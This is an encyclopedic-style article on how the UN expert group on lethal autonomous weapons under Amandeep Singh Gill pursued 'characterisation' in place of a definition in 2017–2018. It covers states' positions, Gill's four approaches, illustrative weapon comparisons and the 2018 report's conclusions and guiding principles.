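# The "characterisation" approach to lethal autonomous weapons in the UN expert group, 2017–2018

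## Why the expert group began without a definition: the chair's 2017 food-for-thought paper

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are, in the broadest usage, weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. States had no agreed definition of the term when a United Nations expert group took up the subject in November 2017. Under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who chaired it for two years, the group went ahead without one. It turned to "characterisation", which means gathering the features that seem relevant to such weapons without fixing which weapons a future rule would cover. States adopted a characterisation by consensus in September 2026.

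### The treaty and its expert group

The group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. UN Geneva (2017) counted 125 parties to the convention. Separate protocols restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and, since 1995, blinding lasers. The laser protocol banned those weapons in advance, so opponents of autonomous weapons often cite it as a precedent.

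The CCW takes its decisions by consensus, so any participating state can block one. For example, the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's meeting of the parties records that the chairperson presented a revised agenda, but the parties did not reach consensus on it, so the meeting used the August version instead. The expert group worked under the same rule, so any definition of LAWS needed the consent of states that might want to build these weapons as well as states that wanted to ban them.

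Before formal work began, the parties gave their chair a mandate in 2013 to convene an informal meeting of experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. France chaired the first in 2014, and Germany chaired two more in 2015 and 2016. According to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, only Israel and the United States explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons in the early talks, while Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans to do so.

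In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them, and named Gill its chair. He was then India's permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The mandate covered "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS, a phrase that describes a field of technology without defining a class of weapon. As chair, Gill could frame the questions, draft the report and issue a summary on his own responsibility, but he could not make decisions for the states.

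He also had half the meeting time the parties had planned. The mandate provided for ten days of meetings in 2017, in two sessions. The CCW's president cancelled the first session because parties had not paid their dues, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), an account by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Brazil, which had paid nothing since 2010, owed most of the money. It settled its debt later in the year, and 86 countries met in Geneva from 13 to 17 November.

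### Why the choice of a definition was political

A definition in a treaty decides which objects its rules apply to. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a working paper for the November session, gives the example of "remotely-delivered mine", a term whose definition in the CCW's protocol on mines determines which mines fall under a particular set of restrictions. A working definition is more provisional and is meant to keep a discussion on one subject. A characterisation is looser still. It may list features such as the ability to choose a target or the absence of a human supervisor after launch, and leave open whether a weapon with one or both of them would fall under any rule.

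The definition of LAWS would determine which weapons any rules covered, so states that wanted different rules had reason to want different definitions. The clearest example was the dispute over whether LAWS already existed. France, Germany and Russia wanted the term to cover only future systems, while Brazil and Egypt said it could include existing technology. Even a complete ban would leave every weapon now in service untouched under the first definition, but it might cover some of them under the second.

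Several proposed definitions were in circulation, and each had consequences of this kind. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defined an autonomous weapon by its "critical functions", which are selecting targets and using force against them. Neil Davison, an ICRC adviser, explained the choice in a chapter of *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017), published for the session. The definition covers some existing missile defences, loitering munitions (which wait over an area before they strike) and sentry weapons. Davison wrote that it marks out a broad field for legal analysis without immediately identifying which systems raise legal concerns. In that respect it is much like a characterisation.

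The United Kingdom used a far more demanding definition, under which an autonomous system had to be able to understand a high level of intent and take appropriate action to bring about a desired state of affairs. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) criticised this kind of approach in *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*. It argued that, since fully autonomous systems do not yet exist, requiring the whole system to be autonomous pushes the debate far into the future and ignores the partly autonomous weapons already in use. The institute added that the British approach won little support at the meeting.

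The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a non-governmental group, took the opposite approach and suggested defining these weapons as systems that, once launched, select targets and apply violent force "without meaningful human control". This definition includes the objection to the weapons. A state that accepts it and considers meaningful human control indispensable has nearly accepted a ban.

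*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had examined the choice among such wordings. It deals with "concerns, characteristics and definitional approaches" and is meant to help states set policy. The pairing of characteristics with definitions was thus already familiar in UN research on the subject. Gill's group had several definitions to choose from but had not agreed on any of them.

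### The paper and the chair's two aims

Gill's food-for-thought paper was the first working paper of the November session (CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.1). Chairs use such papers to steer a discussion without asking anyone to adopt a text. Ambassador Biontino of Germany wrote one before the informal meeting of 2015 to outline the issues the meeting would cover. *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a list kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, contains only one food-for-thought paper by Gill.

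According to Wareham, the three-page paper raised broad questions about the technological, military, and legal and ethical implications of emerging technologies in the area of LAWS. Wareham does not list definition among its themes. A list of questions suited a chair bound by consensus, because no state had to accept an answer before the talks could begin.

Technology came first, and Gill used the term broadly. In his introduction to the UNODA volume, he asked for a thorough review of the technology domain "writ large" as well as its military uses, and he thought the group could also learn from the emerging law on self-driving cars. At the session's first expert panel, Wareham reports, Gill tried to draw out the broader issues, but the panellists and states as different as Brazil, France, Russia and Sierra Leone kept returning to autonomous weapons themselves. Two of the experts said that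 states could verify a ban much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention, with help from industry.

In *The Implications of Emerging Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Bode and Huelss (2017) repeated two of Gill's questions about military effects: whether deploying LAWS could lower the threshold for the use of force, and whether it could "enhance asymmetric deployment of force or covert use of force". A state could consider either question under any of the definitions above, though its answer might well depend on which weapons it had in mind.

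Bode and Huelss, two researchers at the University of Kent, thought that the threshold would fall, and argued from the record of armed drones. States that used drones against terrorist suspects had stretched the legal standards for self-defence, especially the rule that an attack must be imminent and the rule that ties a non-state group's acts to the state whose territory is struck. This created grey areas in which force was easier to justify. They thought autonomous weapons would probably follow the same path, and that military practice would then set the norms. They warned that this would go unchallenged until states agreed on a definition of LAWS, autonomy, or the acceptable degree of human control. The argument rests on an analogy with drones, but it identifies a risk of postponing definitions that could be missed if the question is treated as purely procedural.

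The third theme, law and ethics, had its own panel on the Tuesday afternoon. Marie-Hélène Parizeau presented the findings of UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, which held that no one can delegate to a machine the moral responsibility for taking a human life. States then asked how adequate existing law was and how open governments were about their reviews of new weapons.

Gill stated his aims more directly in his introduction to the UNODA volume. The group's two immediate tasks were to establish the "ground truth" about the technology and its military applications, and to develop a common understanding of "concepts and other linguistic framing devices". An objective exploration of policy options could begin in the next stage. This order put shared vocabulary before any decision about rules. His examples of framing devices, "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement",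 both describe what people do, whereas a definition of LAWS would describe a machine. In the foreword to the same volume, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, noted that no agreed definition existed, that each contributor used a different one, and that definitions would probably play a key role in the negotiations.

### The debate of November 2017

Gill invited comments on his paper on the afternoon of Wednesday 15 November, and sixteen delegations spoke. The fullest account is Acheson's *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (2017), written for Reaching Critical Will, which favoured a ban. Much of the discussion was about policy, which Gill had wanted to leave for later. Algeria, Argentina, Chile, Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan called for a prohibition. France and Germany thought a prohibition was premature and proposed a political declaration. Switzerland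 was sympathetic to their proposal, partly because a declaration could spell out the characteristics of these weapons.

States disagreed over the two phrases Gill had offered as examples. The Netherlands accepted autonomous weapons as long as they stayed under meaningful human control in the "wider loop", the whole process around an attack. Brazil answered that the wider loop may help establish who is responsible, but that a weapon's compatibility with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, depends on control in the "inner loop". The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment" and argued that no fixed minimum of control could suit every weapon.

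The disagreement over definition was, if anything, worse. Most states wanted at least a working definition as the next step. Argentina asked for a precise and unequivocal one, and Italy considered a definition the basis for everything else. Israel said it was too early to define the weapons, while the United Kingdom said it was too early to ban them before the group had defined them. Acheson called this combination a catch-22. Under a consensus rule, Israel could block a definition, and the British condition for discussing a ban would then never be met. Egypt rejected the premise that a definition had to come first, recalling that states had started work on blinding lasers without one.

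Finland suggested that, because the weapons were inherently difficult to define, states could categorise the main components of autonomy, which is close to what the group later did. Russia agreed that identifying primary characteristics was a first task but refused to include targeting. It argued that machines already did some targeting better than people, and that defining LAWS by targeting would imply taking that function away from machines. Characterisation could postpone the argument about scope, but states would still disagree about which features to list, because Russia's objection applies to a list as much as to a definition.

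Three of the session's working papers show how far apart the starting points were. Belgium's paper, *Towards a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, aimed for a definition. Belgium was not among the states calling for a ban, and it supported the Franco-German declaration, so states that wanted a definition did not always want a prohibition.

The United States wanted to discuss the weapons' characteristics without taking up the question of a ban. In its paper, it argued against writing a working definition as a description of the weapons to prohibit, because delegations would then spend their time negotiating what a rule would cover instead of learning about the issues. This was a reasonable point about method, but it also suited a government that opposed both a treaty and a political declaration. States that wanted a ban could fairly ask how long the learning would last.

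Switzerland proposed a "compliance-based" approach, which starts from the law. Swissinfo described the country as sceptical of a preventive ban but in favour of practical and, if necessary, regulatory measures against any use of LAWS that would violate international law. Acheson reports that, in the debate on Gill's paper, the Swiss delegation called a working definition a useful next step but advised against settling yet on the kind of definition a legal instrument requires. Of the three positions, the Swiss one was closest to the course the group took.

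### From the debate to agenda item 6(a)

Gill presented a first draft of the group's report on Thursday 16 November and an amended one the next day, together with his own summary of the discussions. States adopted the report at about seven that evening. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, they agreed that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including the potential development and use of LAWS, and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. Most delegations found the result unambitious. Gill told them he shared the disappointment from a national perspective, but that it could sharpen the focus of the following year's talks.

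The most heavily negotiated passage, according to Wareham, set out three areas of work for 2018. The first was "characterization of the systems under consideration", to promote a common understanding of concepts and characteristics. The others were the human role in developing and using the technology, and possible options for dealing with the humanitarian and security challenges. The first area is worded much like the second of Gill's two aims, and it committed the group to less than the working definition that most states had asked for. The need for consensus is the most likely reason. Israel could discuss characteristics without conceding that it was time for a definition, and supporters of a ban could treat the same discussion as preparation for a definition.

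A week later the CCW's parties welcomed these conclusions, renewed the group's mandate for ten days of meetings in 2018 and kept Gill as chair. Characterisation became item 6(a) of the group's agenda. When delegations took it up in April 2018, they had a compilation of the views that states had expressed in November and in their working papers. According to a United Nations summary of the session, the compilation served as a "ready reference" for discussing four broad approaches to characterisation.

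## Four ways to characterise an autonomous weapon: the April 2018 session

The session ran from 9 to 13 April 2018, and 84 countries took part, by Wareham's count. After a general exchange of views, delegates first held three three-hour meetings on characterisation. They took no formal decisions that week. The main record is the Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), a twelve-page account that Gill released on 25 April on his own responsibility. It describes four approaches to characterisation, which delegates used as a reference point.

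Each approach is a method for choosing the features that go into a characterisation, so two states could use the same approach and end up with different lists. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 3* (Pytlak, 2018), an issue of Reaching Critical Will's daily newsletter, Gill compared the work to building with Lego, because the elements and approaches might or might not fit together. He thought the choice of approach mattered less than the common understandings it led to. He also asked delegates to keep in mind that a characterisation should be intelligible and should not prejudge the regulatory response or stigmatise technology. His annex to the report of the Group of Governmental Experts (2018) repeated the four descriptions almost word for word and added that other approaches remained possible.

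### How each approach works

In the separative approach, states take the characteristics and concepts that anyone has proposed and sort them by whether they are relevant to the objectives and purposes of the CCW. They set aside the irrelevant ones (the "via negativa", in Gill's term) and gather the definitely relevant ones (the "via positiva"). This can go quickly, because states that cannot agree on what LAWS are may still agree on some things they are not. France preferred the via negativa for its clarity, and said that LAWS did not yet exist and would not include automated or existing remote-controlled systems.

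Switzerland also recommended the separative approach but reached a very different result. It considered the critical functions the most relevant feature and a weapon's mobility unimportant. It did not want to exclude weapons that have an off switch or can change from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous. Pakistan favoured the same approach and would count any system that can kill without human input. The approach is weak because it tests features for relevance to the CCW's purposes, which are so broad that each of these states could apply the test in good faith and still arrive at the list that suited its policy.

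In the cumulative approach, states first add whole categories of characteristics to a master list, then assess the entries against technical, legal-humanitarian or political-security criteria. Gill's examples included physical performance, such as mobility and speed, targeting performance, and the human-machine interface, meaning the points at which people can direct, supervise or stop a weapon. He also mentioned secondary characteristics such as reliability, predictability and subordination to command. The method produces a detailed profile of the features that matter, and it suits a group that works by consensus because every state can see its concerns on the list before anyone judges them.

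The cumulative approach, which defines an autonomous weapon by a list of features, does not settle how many of them a weapon must have. China, for example, named five that any definition should include: lethality, total autonomy, the impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and self-evolution. If a weapon must have all five, adding a way to switch it off would exclude it, but if one is enough, every lethal weapon would qualify. Germany leaned towards the cumulative approach, while Austria thought technical and cumulative definitions unhelpful and wanted to determine how much human control was necessary.

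The accountability approach begins with the functions and types of decision that people hand over to a machine. States then consider the context and scenario of use, and evaluate both the technology and the human interface to see whether states and individuals remain accountable. The outcome is a judgement about a weapon in a particular use. The approach avoids levels of autonomy, the scales that rank machines from manual to fully autonomous, because a single grade for a whole machine would hide how autonomous its critical functions are. Delegations pointed out that a semi-autonomous machine can have highly autonomous critical functions, while a highly autonomous machine may have no autonomy in those functions at all. A drone that flies itself but leaves every shot to a pilot on the ground would be an example of the latter.

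But the judgement may change when the weapon moves to another battlefield, so a treaty could not easily use it to list restricted weapons. The idea was also hard to follow. In Pytlak's account of Gill's spoken introduction, the approach would use levels of autonomy and loss of human control as benchmarks instead of characterising the systems. In the written summary, the approach avoids both. Gill may have changed the idea after hearing the debate, or his listeners may have misunderstood it.

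Gill's summary describes the purpose-oriented and effect-based approach in one sentence, as one that "focuses on desirable and undesirable consequences" of possible weapons. He told the meeting that states would work backwards from the purpose they wanted to the characteristics of the systems. His example was Mexico, which preferred to start from the law instead of from lethality or autonomy. This approach gives every feature on the resulting list a reason for being there, which a master list can't guarantee. But states first have to agree on the consequences, and they were far apart. Cuba worried about regional stability, proliferation and arms races, while the United States had submitted a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology.

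In discussing this approach, some delegations said that "policy should drive definitions", a point Pytlak attributes to Estonia. Germany likewise held that states needed an idea of the regulatory framework they wanted before they could establish a working definition, and the United States saw no need for a specific definition without an agreed political outcome. This position is hard to reconcile with Gill's request not to prejudge the regulatory response. The Netherlands and the ICRC agreed with Gill and wanted a broad common understanding that assumed no outcome. If Estonia was right, such an understanding could organise the discussion, but states would have to rewrite it once they knew what rule they wanted.

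### Two weapons compared

A concrete weapon makes the differences easier to see. That week, under the next agenda item, on the human role, delegations discussed an existing system for defending against rockets, artillery and mortars. The summary does not name the presenter, but the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), a later statement to the group, lists an American slide show from April 2018 on the Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar System, or C-RAM. Delegations did not apply the four approaches to this system. The comparison below is only an illustration, and the second weapon in it is hypothetical.

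C-RAM combines a land-based version of the Phalanx gun with equipment for detecting threats, warning people and directing fire. The need for it arose in Iraq in 2004. In *Expert Meeting*, the ICRC's record of a March 2016 meeting, one speaker called it semi-autonomous, a mix of human decisions and automation, and reported that it had shot down incoming fire in hundreds of attacks since 2005. But the next speaker, Ajey Lele of India's Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, described this class of weapon, counter-rocket, artillery and mortar systems, as fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets, and gave Israel's Iron Dome as his example. Gill's summary used neither label. It described high levels of automation and some autonomous functions, which provide the necessary speed, with an operator who can intervene.

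The hypothetical weapon is a small armed aircraft that patrols an area looking for military vehicles. It is built with a set of target types, but it keeps learning from its sensors after launch and can add new types. Its operators can recall it by radio.

Under the Swiss version of the separative approach, both weapons have the relevant feature because both can select and engage a target, regardless of the gun's speed or the aircraft's mobility. The French version excludes C-RAM from the start as an existing automated system, leaving only the aircraft.

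The cumulative approach would cover much more. C-RAM reacts very fast, attacks a narrow class of objects within set limits, and has an operator in its chain of command. Its targets are projectiles, which lowers the humanitarian risk but does not remove it. The Patriot air-defence system, which is similar but larger, has shot down friendly aircraft by accident. The aircraft would be less predictable than C-RAM, and it would be doubtful whether it was still subordinate to command once it had changed its own set of targets. A political-security test might add the danger that other states or armed groups acquire it. The two profiles differ sharply, but the method sets no threshold above which a weapon counts as a LAWS.

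Assessing accountability would mean identifying who decided what. With C-RAM, people choose the place to defend and the class of object to shoot at, and the machine determines when to fire at a particular shell. The United States argued in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), its working paper for the August session, that less human involvement may be more appropriate in such systems because they hit projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. It also conceded that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little, if any, judgement. The operator's presence is therefore weaker evidence of human judgement than it seems, and the stronger case for C-RAM rests on the decisions people made before the attack.

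That case cannot be made for the learning aircraft. The engineers who trained it, the lawyers who reviewed it and the commander who launched it all approved a set of targets, but the aircraft may have changed that set since. One delegation asked that week whether a self-learning weapon would need a new legal review each time it was used. Under the accountability approach, the answer would matter more than whether the aircraft could be recalled.

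Under the purpose-oriented approach, a state that cares most about protecting soldiers and civilians would have little reason to restrict C-RAM. Greece had already said on the opening day that the group should leave out defensive weapons such as missile interceptors (Pytlak, 2018, *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*). The learning aircraft is also desirable in one respect, because militaries want target recognition that can adapt when an enemy changes tactics. Its undesirable consequence is an attack on something that no person chose as a target. Working backwards from that consequence, states would identify the ability to redefine targets as the feature to watch. A state more worried about an arms race might work backwards to cost or ease of copying instead, which could bring C-RAM back into the discussion.

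The aircraft could count as an autonomous weapon under every approach, but whether C-RAM does depends on the method and on the state applying it. The choice of method therefore matters most for weapons already in service, in which states also have the most direct military interests.

### The lists that delegations produced

Delegations did not choose one of the four approaches. They suggested many features and interpretations, from which Gill's summary gives five descriptions of the systems in question:

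- a weapon outside both human control and the chain of command once someone has activated it;
- a system that understands higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action without depending on human oversight;
- a system that enters a complex, adaptive self-learning mode after launch;
- an adaptive system that finds its way through a complex environment by redefining scenarios and approaches;
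- a rules-based system that can switch to an autonomous mode.

The second description is close to the 2017 British definition. The hypothetical aircraft fits the third, and C-RAM fits none of them easily, except perhaps the last. No item on the list mentions selecting a target or using force, although the ICRC, Switzerland, Panama and others had made these functions central. Russia still opposed defining LAWS through these functions alone. Different delegations suggested the five descriptions, and the Group of Governmental Experts did not choose among them.

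The summary also lists five borderline cases. Delegations discussed whether each should fall under the group's mandate, but Gill recorded no answer for any of them. The cases were: systems with a manual override or a mechanism to destroy or deactivate themselves; technologically advanced systems with no autonomy; rules-based systems under a clear chain of command; learning systems that only offer options; and close-in weapons that autonomously engage incoming targets within clearly defined parameters (C-RAM belongs to this family). The learning systems raise the question of how much a human's choice matters when a machine has prepared the options.

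Delegations listed several of the hardest questions for later discussion, including lethality. Some considered it essential because the mandate contains the word, while Ireland, Switzerland, Austria, Sweden and Canada had come to see the term as unhelpful or even problematic. The ICRC preferred to speak of the use of force, which fits existing law better. The point is still in dispute. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that a system is lethal in the relevant sense only if its makers designed it to be, since almost anything can kill in use, even a hammer. By that test, C-RAM, a weapon built to destroy projectiles, might not count as a lethal system.

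The group also postponed deciding whether a weapon with a stop button could count as a LAWS. China treated the impossibility of termination as a defining feature, which would exclude any such weapon, while Switzerland did not want a stop button to exclude anything. It also left for later whether LAWS already existed and how far self-learning should count as a characteristic. Many delegations thought they could proceed step by step without agreeing on every characteristic at the outset. This kept the discussion going under a consensus rule, but the postponed questions decide most cases. Three of them bear on C-RAM, and only self-learning distinguishes the hypothetical aircraft from an ordinary loitering munition.

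Some participants doubted that the exercise was worth the time. Pytlak found Gill's framework useful, though it did not always match the way states presented their own ideas. Pytlak also observed that states sometimes talked past one another because they combined separate aspects of the discussion. Participation in the informal session was not especially wide. Costa Rica warned against an unending discussion of technical components. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, speaking for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018), objected to chasing definitions of LAWS "down the rabbit hole of AI", which he thought drew attention away from the urgent issues. Delegations partly agreed with these critics. They held that purely technical criteria could serve only as a reference point for a characterisation, because the technology was changing so fast.

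### The expert panel

On Thursday 12 April, Gill asked five independent experts for the pros and cons of different ways of characterising the technology. He named approaches centred on technology or capability, approaches centred on human control or supervision, and "other", which was a simpler division than his own four approaches. By his account, none of the experts ranked the alternatives, but their remarks show what each would consider first.

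Mary Cummings of Duke University, a former US Navy fighter pilot, divided the release of a weapon into the roles of decider, executor and validator. With drones, she said, a human decides, a robot executes and a human validates, whereas with LAWS a computer would validate. Her scheme characterises a weapon by the role that passes to the machine, which is close to the accountability approach and more precise than most of the delegations' descriptions. Dominique Lambert, a philosopher of science at the University of Namur, distinguished between assisting a decision and taking one. A machine could supply information to a judge, he argued, but could not replace the judge, and nobody could hold it accountable or punish it. On his view, a learning system that only offers options would be acceptable, though Gill noted that people working with machines tend to give them more responsibility.

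The engineers on the panel focused more on how the systems work. Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology contrasted rules-based systems, which she considered easier to hack, with machine learning, whose decisions are hard to explain. She thought a hybrid might suit military use. Anthony Gillespie of University College London wanted success criteria for each task in the targeting process, so that a machine would operate within limits set by people. He believed it should be possible to define the level of authority for a machine's decisions.

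Viacheslav Pshikhopov, who directs a robotics institute at Russia's Southern Federal University, based his argument on the weapons' effects. He said that human error causes 10 per cent of total losses in unmanned systems, and cited an American example in which machines identified moving objects with fewer errors than people did. He asked whether IHL was better served by an operator who makes the wrong decision and lets people die or by a "smart" weapon that causes far fewer casualties. That comparison depends on the weapon actually causing fewer casualties. Cummings also thought LAWS could become far more discriminating than people, but only if the existing problems of computer perception were solved.

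## What the 2018 report agreed, and the dispute over whether a definition must come first

The group met again from 27 to 31 August 2018 and adopted its report at the end of the session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists drafts of the conclusions from 29, 30 and 31 August and a final version dated 1 September.

States adopted the report's conclusions (CCW/GGE.1/2018/3, paragraphs 21 to 32) by consensus. Annex III is Gill's own summary of both sessions, and no state could veto it.

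The four approaches to characterisation are described only in the annex. The conclusions refer to them only in a clause of paragraph 22, where the Group of Governmental Experts noted that it had "examined different conceptual approaches to characterization". States therefore agreed only that they had examined several approaches, and did not endorse the separative approach or any of the others.

### Paragraph 22, point by point

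The paragraph lists six points, all "without prejudice to any future understanding on characterization". States "noted" these points but "affirmed" the guiding principles in the previous paragraph.

Point (a) records that some delegations considered a working definition essential for dealing fully with the risks, while others thought its absence should not hold up progress. States then agreed, as Gill had asked in April, that neither a characterisation nor a working definition should "predetermine nor prejudge policy choices". In the annex, some delegations still maintain that policy should drive definitions, so the consensus text reflects only one side's view on this question.

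Under point (b), purely technical characteristics such as physical performance, endurance or sophistication in targeting "may alone not be sufficient", because technology changes quickly. This wording is weaker than that of the April summary of the Group of Governmental Experts, in which technical criteria "were not sufficient", and it leaves more room for states whose own lists are largely technical.

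Point (c) deals with learning and with autonomy as a spectrum. States wanted further study of self-learning, which they described as learning without externally fed training data, and of self-evolution, which they described as change without human design inputs. A target-recognition system that engineers train on labelled images before deployment would meet neither description. States also saw difficulties in setting a general threshold of autonomy on technical criteria alone, because the understanding of autonomy shifts with the technology and one weapon may have different degrees of autonomy in different functions. This makes it hard to draw a single line between automated weapons already in service and future autonomous weapons.

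Point (d), an obscure sentence on lethality, provides that the word "lethal" in the mandate "does not prejudice" the rules on the conduct of hostilities. A weapon that wounds people or destroys a house therefore remains subject to those rules whether or not anyone calls it lethal. Several delegations had warned that a focus on lethality would overlook injuries to protected people and damage to protected objects. Point (d) meets that concern without settling whether lethality is a defining feature.

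Point (e) calls for more study of autonomy in the targeting cycle, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Autonomy may be present in all or only part of the cycle, and could spread to other settings such as close combat. States did not single out selecting and attacking targets as the functions that matter most. The conclusions use the term "critical functions" only when describing a treaty proposal.

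Only point (f) indicates what a characterisation should contain. It describes a focus on the human element in the use of force, and on its interface with machines, as "necessary in addressing accountability and responsibility". The other points identify features that are insufficient or need more study. States did not list features that a LAWS has anywhere in paragraph 22.

### From five descriptions to nine

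The annex was less restrained. The five descriptions suggested in April had become nine by August. The four new ones were:

- a system that partly or fully replaces a person in tasks governed by IHL when force is used, especially during targeting;
- a system that can select and attack targets without human intervention;
- a fully autonomous system, meaning unmanned technical means, other than ammunition, that carry out combat and support tasks without any participation of an operator;
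- a weapon that can act autonomously in delivering effects to a target, and perhaps also in detecting and selecting it, with autonomy ranging from basic automation to full autonomy.

These additions filled a serious gap, because the April list had left out target selection and the use of force. The second closely follows the ICRC's definition. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a chapter from the Russian think tank PIR Center, shows that the third is Russia's. Russia and Ireland had each tabled a working definition in August, and Ireland had urgently called for one the previous November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. So states that wanted a definition could use the characterisation exercise to get their own wording into a UN document.

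The new descriptions did not bring states closer to agreement. For example, states discussed an anti-tank artillery system that had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. A person chooses the target area, and the warhead then releases two munitions. Each munition scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. It fires a metal slug if it detects a target and destroys itself if it does not. Nobody can stop the munitions after release. The system fits the second new description because it can select and attack targets without human intervention, but Russia's wording excludes it because it is ammunition.

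Gill also made a smaller change to one of the April descriptions, which covered a system that understands higher-level intent and does not depend on human oversight and control. By August, he had added the words "although these may still be present". An operator's oversight would therefore no longer be enough to exclude such a system from the category.

### The sunrise slide

In April, Gill had shown delegations three slides on the human role. The first, which he called the "sunrise slide", listed in chronological order four "touchpoints" at which people can influence a weapon: research and development; testing and evaluation; deployment, command and control; and use and abort. Some delegations wanted to add an earlier stage, for national policy or the decision to buy a weapon, and a later one, for assessing its use. The final report includes both, making six touchpoints, from political direction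 before development to post-use assessment. It also adds training to the deployment stage.

The slide also showed who might regulate each stage. National rules could cover every stage, but international and industry rules might not. In *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, Gill (2020) acknowledged that this could look like an attempt to put development and testing beyond international regulation. He answered that the reach of international rules was still undecided, and that states already apply IHL within their own systems when they review new weapons.

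Another slide listed the four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns that delegations used to describe the human role. These words combine into 192 possible phrases, including "ensuring meaningful human control" and "preserving sufficient human judgment". States had argued over such phrases since 2017. The sunrise slide let them discuss what people should do at each stage before choosing a phrase, and Gill credits it with moving the group past the conceptual debate.

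Delegations had already concluded that technical features were not enough, so the slide affected the debate on characterisation by giving them another kind of feature to consider, such as who tests a weapon, who launches it and who can call it back. In the annex, delegations linked the two agenda items explicitly. They argued that a focus on the level, nature and primacy of human control was logical given the purpose of the CCW, and some suggested studying specific weapons and scenarios to advance both items at once. Point (f) of paragraph 22 is the agreed, more cautious version of this idea.

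However, a state that counts control at six stages can more easily claim that a weapon is under human control when nobody can intervene in the attack itself. For example, people design, test and aim the anti-tank system, but have no part in what happens after the munitions separate. Some delegations answered that spreading control over the stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability runs through all of them. This does not address Brazil's 2017 objection, which was about control in the "inner loop" of an attack, because a commander can be fully responsible for a weapon that nobody can stop.

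The agreed text on human control is weak. Human responsibility for the use of force "must be retained". This may include intervening while a weapon operates if compliance with IHL requires it, but only "to the extent possible or feasible". Gill wrote in the annex that delegations generally viewed human control as a core concept, but the conclusions use the phrase "human control" only where they describe some states' proposals.

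### The ten possible guiding principles

Delegations described the "Possible Guiding Principles" as an "early harvest" from the year's discussions. In shortened form, the ten are:

1. IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS.
2. Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines.
3. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using emerging weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
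4. States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.
5. They should consider security against hacking and the risks of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorists.
6. Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of these technologies.
7. States should consider using the technologies to uphold compliance with IHL.
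8. Policy measures should not anthropomorphise the technologies.
9. They should not hamper peaceful uses.
10. The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

Under the second principle, no one can avoid responsibility by saying that the machine made the decision. The principle applies to the weapon's entire life cycle, as the sunrise slide does, so responsibility begins before a commander launches an attack. The third covers development as well as use, but it requires accountability "in accordance with applicable international law" and so creates no new liability. Neither principle addresses the hardest case, in which a learning system does something that its developers and its commander could not have foreseen. States had agreed that someone must answer for the result, but not on who that should be or how much that person must have known.

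Legal reviews under the fourth principle could prevent some of these cases. Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the August expert panel that such reviews would be difficult. A state must decide when a change to an existing system calls for a new review, what criteria to apply and how to deal with the uncertainty that makes testing hard. Delegates also pointed out that outsiders can hardly judge the quality of reviews because states publish so few.

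None of the ten principles depends on a definition of LAWS. The first applies to "all weapons systems" and the third to "any emerging weapons system", so a state could accept both without deciding whether C-RAM or the anti-tank system is autonomous. This probably helped states agree on the principles. In 2019 they added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction.

### Who wanted a definition first

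Russia (2018) made the fullest case for agreeing on a definition first, in a working paper for the April session. It complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality". Because states disagreed over whether LAWS already existed, delegations were using the same name for different things. Russia thought progress would be difficult until states clarified a working definition and the basic functions of these weapons. It was still making a similar complaint in 2024.

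The confusion was real, but Russia's requirements for a definition were very hard to meet. Russia wanted the definition to describe the types of weapon covered and the conditions for producing, testing and using them, allow for future developments, and be understood in the same way by scientists, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. It also wanted to exclude drones and existing highly automated systems. Since Russia held that no LAWS were yet in operation, states would have had to describe in detail something that, in its view, did not yet exist. Russia did not expect the human element to solve the problem either. It doubted that anyone could develop criteria for "significant" human control, and wanted to leave the forms of control to each state.

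Russia's wording became narrower during the year. In April it quoted its defence ministry's working definition, which included unmanned systems that an operator controls remotely. Its August proposal covered only systems that work without an operator taking any part.

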